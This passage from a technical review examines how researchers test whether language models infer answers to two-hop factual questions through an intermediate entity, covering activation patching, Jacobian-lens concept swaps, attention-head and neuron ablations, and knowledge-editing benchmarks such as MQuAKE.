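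Patchscopes found the right final answer at the last token in 33–65% of the questions that the models got wrong. The models may have retrieved the answer but then output another word. Or the second prompt may have completed a lookup that the original run never finished, much as back-patching does. The rates are close to those for repairs at the last token (36–62%).

False positives can also occur by chance. For a 32-layer model, Biran and colleagues inserted each of 32 hidden states at about 32 layers and sampled three continuations each time, or about 3,000 attempts for one token of one question. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the bridge by accident, at least one would succeed in about 26% of cases. The attempts aren't independent, and a name like John Lennon is less likely to come up by accident than a country. Researchers could estimate the true rate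 by counting how often the same procedure produces the bridge from a different question.

The opposite error is to miss a bridge that the model uses. Wang and colleagues warn that chance accuracy shows only that the probe couldn't recover the information at that token with that prompt. A model may hold the bridge in a form that a linear classifier can't separate, or spread it over several tokens. This may be why Johnston and colleagues' probes failed to distinguish inference from recall.

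The final answer offers a way to estimate how often a tool misses something. When a model answers correctly, its last token must carry the answer by the end of the network, yet Patchscopes found it there in only 71–86% of correct cases. If it is equally good at finding bridges and makes no false detections, we can divide one rate by the other. For Llama 3 8B this gives

0.46 / 0.74 ≈ 62%

of correct answers with a bridge at the head entity, instead of the 46% that Patchscopes found. For the two Pythia models it gives about 94%. The estimates would be too high if some detections were accidents, and too low if bridges are harder to read than answers, which seems likely because the model is about to say the answer but may never need to say the bridge.

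## Changing the intermediate answer inside the model

Suppose a researcher finds a representation of Texas in a model's hidden states as it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model may retrieve the state whenever it processes the city's name, yet get "Austin" from a direct link with Dallas. To test whether the model uses Texas to answer, the researcher can replace that representation with one of California. If the model looks up the capital of the state it has retrieved, it should now answer "Sacramento", even though the prompt still names Dallas. If it uses only the direct link, it should still answer "Austin".

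Researchers usually change the intermediate answer by activation patching. They run the model on "the capital of the state containing Oakland is" and record the hidden state that represents California. They then run the Dallas prompt, overwrite the matching hidden state with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers run. The recorded state comes from a different question, unlike in back-patching, and the researchers predict a particular wrong answer, Sacramento.

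### Controls for a replacement

Almost any large disturbance can stop a model from answering "Austin", so a changed answer is weak evidence of two-hop inference. A switch to "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence, because nothing in the Dallas prompt points to it. But the recorded state comes from a run that produces "Sacramento". If the researcher copies that state from a late layer, it may already contain the answer, and the model could output it without a second lookup.

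The table lists four replacements that together deal with these problems. The predictions follow from the definitions.

| What replaces Texas | Question about Dallas's state | Answer if the model uses the bridge | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from the Oakland prompt | Capital | Sacramento | Whether the bridge determines the answer |
| Texas, from a prompt about Houston | Capital | Austin | Whether replacement itself does damage |
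| A random vector of the same size | Capital | Not systematically Sacramento | Whether any disturbance has the same effect |
| California, from the Oakland prompt | Largest city | Los Angeles | Whether the inserted state already carries "Sacramento" |

The Houston test also shows whether the model represents Texas the same way regardless of which city leads to it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used this kind of same-bridge replacement in small models trained from scratch. The studies of larger models described below rely mainly on other controls.

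### Texas and California in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They swapped smaller units called features instead of whole hidden states, because a hidden state carries many things besides the name of a U.S. state.

To find the features, they used a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*. Each layer of a transformer combines attention with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. The researchers trained a substitute for Haiku's MLPs with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognizable concept. They then worked in three steps:

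1. They ran the substitute on the Dallas prompt, kept Haiku's own attention patterns, and added a correction for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce.
2. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and discarded the weak contributions. The result is an attribution graph.
3. They labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped related ones by hand.

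In the graph, the Dallas features activate a group for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, these groups promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the features that promote "Austin", bypassing the Texas group. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut on this prompt.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They first inhibited one group at a time by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited the group that promotes capitals, Haiku gave completions that weren't capitals.

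They then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some other replacement features, all for places that aren't US states, had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

Because the researchers grouped the features for California separately from those that promote "Sacramento", they could insert the state without deliberately inserting its capital. A California feature might still partly represent "Sacramento", but this is less likely if the swap happens early enough in the network. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) examined the same two prompts, among others, and found that features that carried over when one city replaced another were on average at layer 6.3, and features that promote a particular output word at layer 16.4.

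The swap shows that Haiku can reach an answer through the state, but not how much of the support for "Austin" normally comes that way, because multiplying the Texas features by a negative number does more than remove them. The method also guarantees part of the agreement between the graph and the interventions, because it holds the features before a chosen layer at fixed values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the changes in Haiku's output as the most important evidence. They also warn that their tools gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are existence proofs, which don't establish how often Haiku reasons this way.

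### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tested more questions on newer Claude models. It used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to find the intermediate answer.

Whereas the logit lens reads a hidden state as it stands, the Jacobian lens first translates it into the form used by the final layer. To obtain the translation, the researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state h at a given layer alters the final hidden states at that token and all later ones. They averaged the result over tokens and 1,000 ordinary texts:

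J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(LayerNorm(J · h) · U)

If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The average picks out words that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, not just the next word of one particular text.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, reproduced this result with a similar prompt on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article didn't repeat the intervention.

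The lens also gives each token its own direction in the space of hidden states. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of the hidden state that lie along their two directions. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new state is

h(new) = h − 4 · v(spider) + 4 · v(ant),

where v(spider) and v(ant) are the two directions. It now has 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything outside these two directions is unchanged. After this swap at every token, Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6.

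The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge with a random item from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the predicted new answer became the model's top choice. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, so Haiku's lower score may be due to chance. Chance can't explain the successes themselves, because a random disturbance would almost never make one predetermined answer the top choice.

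The direction for "ant" might contain a trace of "6", so the swap could insert the answer as well as the bridge. To check this, the researchers compared bridge swaps with direct answer swaps, such as swapping "8" for "6", at different depths. If the bridge swap worked only through this trace, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier. This is a median, so a few of the swaps may still have carried the answer.

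In a second experiment, the researchers used the same swap with different questions. They replaced the model's internal state for France with the one for China in prompts that asked for France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. An inserted state that carried only "Beijing" could not have produced all three answers. These prompts name the country, so they test how the model uses an entity but not how it infers one.

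In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps succeeded (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Most failures occurred when the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap, and number words had the lowest success rate. The model may handle small numbers differently, or represent them in a form that the lens doesn't match.

### Most of a readable bridge has little effect

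Gurnee and colleagues also located the bridge without the lens. For China, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that imply the country through different clues and ask different questions about it. They then subtracted the average for all the bridges in the test. Because the questions differ, no single answer should dominate the result.

They split this representation into two parts, one built from at most 25 lens directions and the other containing the remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

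| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two bridges | 60% |
| The part built from lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original values | 6% |

The part of the representation built from lens directions accounted for only about 10–15% of its variance but most of its effect on the answer. A probe could therefore detect China mainly from information that hardly influences the answer. This is a strong reason to prefer interventions to decoding, and it may help explain why researchers often find the bridge even when the model answers incorrectly.

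The researchers use the term "J-space" for the states that can be built from a few lens directions, and compare it to a shared workspace that many parts of the network can read. Anthropic invited outside responses, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The evidence convinced him that models store some intermediate results in such a space, but not that every detail of the paper's account is right.

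Nanda also points out that if only one circuit writes a concept and only one other reads it, the model doesn't need to store it in a shared form. A lens swap would then miss the intermediate answer, so a failed swap doesn't prove that the model answered without one.

### When recall and inference run in parallel

Lindsey and colleagues found inference and recall both operating on a single prompt. The result of a swap then depends on which route is stronger, so the swap results don't show that Sonnet 4.5 infers the answer to 70% of the two-hop prompts and recalls the other 30%.

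Suppose each route adds independently to the scores of possible answers. The two-step route adds *a* to the capital of whichever state is the bridge, and the direct route from Dallas adds *b* to Austin. Replacing Texas with California then moves *a* from Austin to Sacramento but leaves *b* on Austin.

| | Score of Austin | Score of Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | a + b | 0 |
| After the swap | b | a |

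Sacramento wins only if *a* is greater than *b*. In a made-up test of 100 questions, the results might look like this:

| Questions | Two-step route (a) | Direct route (b) | Old answer after swap | New answer after swap | Swap succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 30 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | No |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | No |

The success rate is 50%, although the two-step route contributes to the answer on 80 questions. On the 30 questions in the middle row, the model both infers and recalls the answer, and either route alone might have been enough.

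The change in the gap between the two answers' scores is more informative than the success rate. Before the swap, the new answer trails the old one by a + b, and afterwards it leads by a − b, a change of 2a. The gap changes by 12, 8 and 0 points in the three groups, so a researcher could detect the two-step route in the middle group even though the answer stays the same.

An incomplete swap also lowers the success rate. If it redirects only 60% of the two-step contribution in the first group, the old answer scores 0.4 × 6 + 2 = 4.4 and the new one scores 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so the swap fails even though the two-step route is three times as strong as the direct one.

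A swap that is too strong has the opposite effect. At double strength, the old answer in the middle group scores 4 − 8 + 5 = 1 and the new one scores 8, so the swap succeeds even though the direct route is normally stronger. Some of the extra successes that Gurnee and colleagues obtained at double strength may have happened this way. The same caution applies to the negative values that Lindsey and colleagues gave the Texas features.

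In a real network, contributions don't just add up, because later layers can respond to a change and partly undo it. But the example still shows why the 70% figure measures only the share of prompts for which the redirected bridge was strong enough to determine the answer under this swap, not how often Sonnet 4.5 infers its answers.

A successful swap also doesn't show that the model used only one bridge. In Shalev and colleagues' account, a model might give some weight to several states, each of which raises the score of its own capital. Moving most of that weight from Texas to California would also produce "Sacramento".

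### Removing intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the contents of the J-space from Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active lens directions at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself.

Accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts was near-perfect before the removal and fell almost to zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers. If the model had stored strong direct links, it should still have answered many of the prompts correctly without the bridge. The drop suggests that direct links were rarely enough for these prompts, unless the removal damaged the links as well.

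The effect on other tasks depended on what they required:

- Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable and picking the odd one out.
- On translation, summaries, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and open trivia questions, it fell well below the level of an undamaged Haiku 4.5.
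- School mathematics problems suffered much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

We would expect the mathematics result if written steps hold the intermediate results instead. The trivia result makes the two-hop result harder to interpret. Many trivia questions require only one fact, so some of the damage on two-hop questions may come from difficulty producing recalled answers in general. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking the model for each fact separately after the same removal.

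The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that didn't name its language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The pattern held across eight passages. To answer the author question, the model has to infer the language and then use it to look up an author, as in a two-hop question. The swap evidently doesn't change the information about language that the model uses to continue the text.

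### Attention heads that carry the bridge

Each attention layer has several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that carry the bridge towards the final answer in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 5,120 heads each. They used two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each model and language, they applied the single-fact check and used shortened questions in all five languages, like those of Biran and colleagues, to filter out shortcuts.

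A head may matter for a two-hop question simply because it helps the model produce any answer at all. To exclude such heads, Kim and colleagues measured each head's importance in three conditions, using estimates of how much weakening the head would affect the answer:

- First hop: "What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" (Canada)
- Two hops: "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" (Ottawa)
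- Second hop with the bridge given: "What is the capital of Canada?" (Ottawa)

They expressed each importance as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for all heads, written z, and combined the three:

score = z(first hop) + z(two hops) − z(second hop).

A head that scores 2 in every condition gets a combined score of 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If it scores 2 in the first two conditions and 0 when the question supplies Canada, its combined score is 4. The subtraction therefore gives higher scores to heads that matter only when the model has to infer the bridge.

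The score can't distinguish a head that helps find Canada from one that carries Canada into the second lookup, because both would matter in the first two conditions and not in the third. Ranking the heads by the two-hop condition alone, without the contrast, gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.96) but a longer list of candidates, 305 instead of 191 in Llama.

The researchers started with the heads that scored highly in all five languages and kept those that were harmful to remove individually, which left 70 in Llama and 42 in Qwen. Replacing the whole group's outputs with average values raised the loss on correct two-hop answers by 0.84 to 2.07, depending on the model and language. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers raised it by at most 0.053. Since the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, an increase of 2.07 cuts p to about an eighth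 of its former value, and an increase of 0.053 cuts it by about 5%.

Some of this difference comes from how the heads were selected, because the random heads didn't have to pass the earlier test of whether removing them did harm. The result also shows damage rather than a switch to a predicted new answer. Kim and colleagues ran this final test only on two-hop questions, so it doesn't show whether the same heads matter when the question already names Canada.

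They also tried doubling the heads' output instead of switching the heads off. On questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, this corrected 37–52% of the failures in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen. Doubling the output of random heads corrected about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. Doubling the selected heads' output also made Llama lose 10.5% of the answers it had previously got right, and Qwen 12.7%.

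Correcting an answer gives more specific evidence than damaging one, but the heads might also strengthen a direct link between Harper and Ottawa. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge only in the layers of a different group of heads, those that matter in one language, and they accepted a head after a single success. A stronger test would replace the general heads' outputs with those from a question about a French citizen and check whether the model answers "Paris".

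### Whether a circuit is unique

More than one group of components may be able to change the answer. Yavuz examined this possibility after a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, with a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons.

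Yavuz used two-hop questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where Simba is the bridge and Scar is the answer. In three small models, he chose 12 neurons for each two-hop question. He set the neurons in each of the 2¹² = 4,096 subsets to the values they take at the end of the first-hop question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and measured the effect. A flip means that the model came to prefer the bridge to the correct answer.

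| Model | Chains that flipped | Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | Flipped chains with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1–6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 11 | 1–8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 10 | 1–7 | 7 of 8 |

Changing twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Separate subsets were found in 13 of the 15 chains where the model had been less sure of the correct answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more sure, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the data.

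If several groups of heads can produce the same change, a researcher who removes one and sees no effect can't conclude that the model doesn't use the bridge. Kim and colleagues' results suggest a similar variety across languages. The groups of heads specific to each language hardly overlapped, but the researchers had already excluded the heads common to all languages, which makes a small overlap more likely.

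Yavuz also found that random neurons can be too weak a control. In a separate test on capital cities, switching off 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the values were nearly the same for every question. Yavuz therefore found no evidence that these neurons carried information about the particular city.

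On the two-hop chains, values from the matching first-hop question cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 152–189%. A cut above 100% means the model now prefers the bridge. Values from an unrelated chain also cut the preference by 85–92%, so about half of the effect may be disruption that doesn't depend on the right bridge.

The change from "Scar" to "Simba" also doesn't demonstrate inference, because the inserted values come from the last token of a question whose correct answer is "Simba" and may simply make the model output that name. An experimenter could test whether the model uses the main character to find the killer by replacing Simba with Hamlet and checking whether the answer changes to "Claudius", who killed Hamlet's father.

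## Editing a stored fact and asking the two-hop question again

Swapping a hidden state changes the intermediate answer for only one run. Researchers can also change the model's parameters to edit the stored fact behind that answer, then ask the two-hop question as usual. For example, they can edit a model's stored fact about gelato so that it comes from Portugal instead of Italy, then ask for the capital of the country where gelato originated.

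| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Country where gelato originated (the bridge) | Italy | Portugal |
| Capital, if the model infers it | Rome | Lisbon |
| Capital, if the model recalls the composed fact | Rome | Rome |

Several methods make such edits without retraining the whole model. ROME adds a matrix Δ to the weights W of one MLP layer,

W′ = W + Δ,

and chooses Δ so that it changes the layer's output when the input represents gelato but hardly affects other inputs. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. MEND trains a second network to convert the gradients from ordinary fine-tuning into an edit.

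### Two benchmarks for edited models

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) took chains of facts from Wikidata and kept the chains for which GPT-J could recall each fact on its own. They changed one or more facts in each chain at random, made sure the final answer changed too, and had ChatGPT write three versions of each question. A model passed if it answered any of the three correctly.

| Edit to GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions correct | Correct with written steps |
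|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

A second dataset used real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. ROME and MEMIT taught GPT-J every new fact, but its multi-hop accuracy fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the methods hard-code new facts instead of integrating them with the model's other knowledge.

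These scores don't measure how often GPT-J recalled an old answer, because they count all wrong answers the same way. A model that answers "Rome" to the gelato question may be recalling the old answer, but "Madrid" would be some other mistake. Recall is also an unlikely explanation for many of the failures with written steps, because a model that writes down the new bridge no longer needs a direct link.

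In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested edits to each hop separately. The edited fact is the first hop in their Compositionality I questions, as in the gelato example, and the second hop in their Compositionality II questions. They counted only successful edits and questions for which the model already knew the other facts. In GPT-2, ROME scored about 38% on both kinds of question, MEMIT 35% and 39%, and MEND 17% and 14%.

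They also read 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. Only 20.5% to 27% of each model's wrong answers were the original answer. The rest were different wrong answers or something like "unknown". The sample covers all their tests, including some that aren't two-hop questions, so the share of original answers may be higher for two-hop questions alone.

Stating the new fact in the prompt often worked better than editing the parameters. On recently added facts, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model got 75% of the Compositionality I questions right this way, compared with 48% after ROME. So the model often had enough stored knowledge to draw the new conclusion, but the prompt names the new bridge, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it from its parameters.

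### Old answers and shared paragraphs

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, used edits to look directly for recalled answers. In their example, a model has learned that the next Olympic Games will take place in Asia. An edit changes the host country from Japan to France, but the model still answers "Asia" when asked for the continent. They counted a failure as a shortcut if the edited model knew each single-hop fact but still gave the old multi-hop answer.

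The experiment tested GPT-J and Llama 2 7B on 3,000 MQuAKE chains, with three questions per chain. Depending on the model and the editing method, the edited model gave the old answer at least once for 14.6% to 24.1% of the chains. The paper's abstract attributes about 20% of the failures to shortcuts, but the 14.6% to 24.1% are shares of all chains, not of failures. Among chains for which the edited model knew each individual fact, the share was between 24% and 37%.

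Ju and colleagues then counted how often the head and answer entities appeared together in Wikipedia. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times, while "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never did. The average count was highest for chains where the models gave the old answer to all three questions. We would expect this if the models had learned a direct link from text that mentions both entities.

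The fame of the entities could produce the same pattern. A model may store facts about famous entities in more places or more firmly, so an edit may leave some of the old information intact. A few very large counts can also dominate an average. Some old answers, such as "English" or "United States of America", are good guesses for any head entity.

Ju and colleagues also zeroed the neurons that contributed most to the original multi-hop answer, for chains whose head and answer had appeared together more than ten times. Old answers became less common in all six combinations of model and editing method, by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points. But the share of chains with a correct new answer rose by at most 2.7 points, and in one combination it fell. If a direct link had merely been hiding a working two-step route, removing it should have produced more correct new answers than this. Pan and colleagues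 write that failed edits "often stem from" such neurons, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

### An edit in the wrong place

An edited model can also give the old answer by doing two-hop inference with the outdated fact. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

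They attribute this to where GPT-J retrieves the capital. When the question names Spain, the model retrieves the capital in early layers, at the country's name, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits. When the model has to infer Spain from Picasso, it retrieves the capital in later layers, at the last token. Zhang and colleagues found that at the last token, the trace of the bridge entity (Spain in this example) peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the answer's trace peaked at layers 21 to 24. Weakening the bridge's trace in the MLP outputs at layers 17 to 21 also reduced those outputs' support for the answer, while weakening an unrelated word had almost no effect.

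On this account, the model infers that Picasso's country is Spain, but then uses a copy of the fact about Madrid that the edit did not change. If so, the answer "Madrid" is not recall of the composed fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) supports the idea that single edits miss some copies. In its tests on GPT-J, writing the same fact into several layers raised two-hop accuracy by 15.5 percentage points.

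Edits to the first hop can fail for a related reason, if the model learns to output "Portugal" without forming a representation of Portugal that the second lookup can use. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *CaKE* by adding practice questions to the training text. In one, Japan is coloured green and the model has to name the capital of the green country. On MQuAKE questions with edits at any position in the chain, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 57.3% of the time after this training, compared with 17.6% after ROME. Both methods started from the same model with the same memorized answers, so many of ROME's failures probably had a cause other than recall.

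### Whether the bridge changes with the edit

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a single-author preprint that measures what happens to the bridge after an edit. Its main test uses 213 MQuAKE questions in which the edit changes the first fact and the model must already know the second, as in the gelato and Lisbon example.

Shi first gives the unedited model the sentence "This is about Portugal" and records its hidden state at "Portugal", then does the same for Italy. After the edit, Shi takes the hidden state *h* at the end of the bridge's description in the two-hop question, "the country where gelato originated", and compares it with each recorded state *e* at the same layer:

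distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

The bridge counts as the new entity if *h* is closer to the state for Portugal than to the state for Italy, and as the old entity otherwise. The second column of the table gives the share of questions whose bridge counts as the new entity at layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B, where the second lookup finishes using the bridge. The other columns give accuracy on the two-hop questions, with the old answers counted as correct for the unedited models and the new answers for the edited ones.

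| Method | Bridge closer to new entity (Qwen 2.5) | Correct, Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct, Llama 3 8B | Correct, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23% | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | about 38% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | about 38% | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 71% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 100% | 71% | 62% | 63% |

AlphaEdit changes early MLP layers, as ROME does, but restricts the change to protect other facts. LEGIBLE, Shi's own method, adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss. One moves *h* towards the recorded state for Portugal, and the other holds the bridges of a few other subjects in place.

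The measure is noisy, since it identifies the new entity in 23% of cases even before the edit, when the model would not be expected to represent it. Fine-tuning raised this share only to about 38%, although the fine-tuned models recalled 97–100% of the new facts when asked directly. In the gelato example, fine-tuning and CaKE both left the answer at "Rome", while LEGIBLE changed it to "Lisbon".

The unedited models answered only about half of the questions correctly with their own facts, so a score of 30% after fine-tuning should be compared with about 50%, not 100%. It is more informative to compare the methods on only the questions that unedited Qwen 2.5 got right. After editing, the model gave the new answer to 37% of these with fine-tuning, 61% with AlphaEdit and 81% with LEGIBLE. A researcher who treated every failure as recall would conclude that the same model had memorized 63%, 39%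 or 19% of the same answers, depending only on the editing method.

Shi also repaired the bridge without further training by replacing its hidden state with the one recorded for the new entity. In Qwen 2.5, on questions phrased as unfinished sentences, this raised the scores of fine-tuning, CaKE and similar methods from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the hidden state of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. A strong direct link from gelato to Rome would have survived the replacement, so many of the failures must have had another cause.

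Questions about invented people provide a further check, because a model can't have memorized the two-hop answers beforehand. When Shi repeated the semi-synthetic test of Balesni and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B got 17% of the two-hop questions right, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. LEGIBLE raised the two-hop score to 49%.

LEGIBLE's high scores don't measure how often the unedited models inferred their answers. The method trains the bridge directly, which may make it clearer than it is for ordinary facts. When Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite true facts already stored in Qwen 2.5, accuracy on new two-hop questions about them rose from 75% to 89%. An unusually clear bridge could override a direct link that normally determines the answer, much as a double-strength swap can.

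LEGIBLE also changed facts it should have left alone. The three models kept only 46–66% of their correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 93–99% after AlphaEdit. If the edit also changed pizza's country of origin to Portugal, "Lisbon" would be weaker evidence that the model had used the edited fact about gelato. Experimenters could check this by asking for the capital of the country where pizza originated, which should still be Rome.

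### What "Lisbon" and "Rome" establish

If the edited model answers "Lisbon", its answer did not come from a stored link from gelato to Rome. The model must have combined the edited fact with stored information about Portugal, unless the editing text supplied the answer. In Shi's data, the answer appeared in the fine-tuning text for 31 of the 213 questions. Without these questions, LEGIBLE's score for Qwen 2.5 was 66% instead of 71%.

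Even then, the answer may come from a direct link between gelato and Lisbon that formed during the edit, as in Lin, Chen and Xu's additive model. The result also applies only to the edited model. Before the edit, the model may have recalled "Rome" without needing the two-step route, even though that route was available.

New answers are weaker evidence when the edit changes the second fact, because the expected answer is the word that the edit trained the model to produce. Models edited with plain fine-tuning answered 81–89% of such questions correctly. A model that has learned to say "Hartford" whenever a question asks for a capital would answer correctly without identifying Picasso's country.

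A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, and its interpretation depends on which wrong answer the model gives. In 25–56% of their errors on Shi's 213 questions, models edited with fine-tuning or CaKE gave the new bridge entity. For example, they answered "Latvia" when asked for the official language of the home country of someone whose citizenship had been edited to Latvian. In these cases the model failed to complete the second hop rather than recalling the old answer.

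If the model still answers "Rome" after the edit, it may be recalling the answer, but it may also be making a default guess or using a bridge that still represents Italy. An experimenter can test the last possibility by inserting the model's internal state for Portugal, as Shi did. If the answer changes to "Lisbon", the edit had not fully changed the bridge, and the original failure is not evidence of memorization. If the model still answers "Rome" but can name Portugal's capital when asked directly, a direct link from gelato to Rome becomes more likely. This inference holds only if the same replacement works on other questions and the model doesn't answer "Rome" when the question leaves out gelato.
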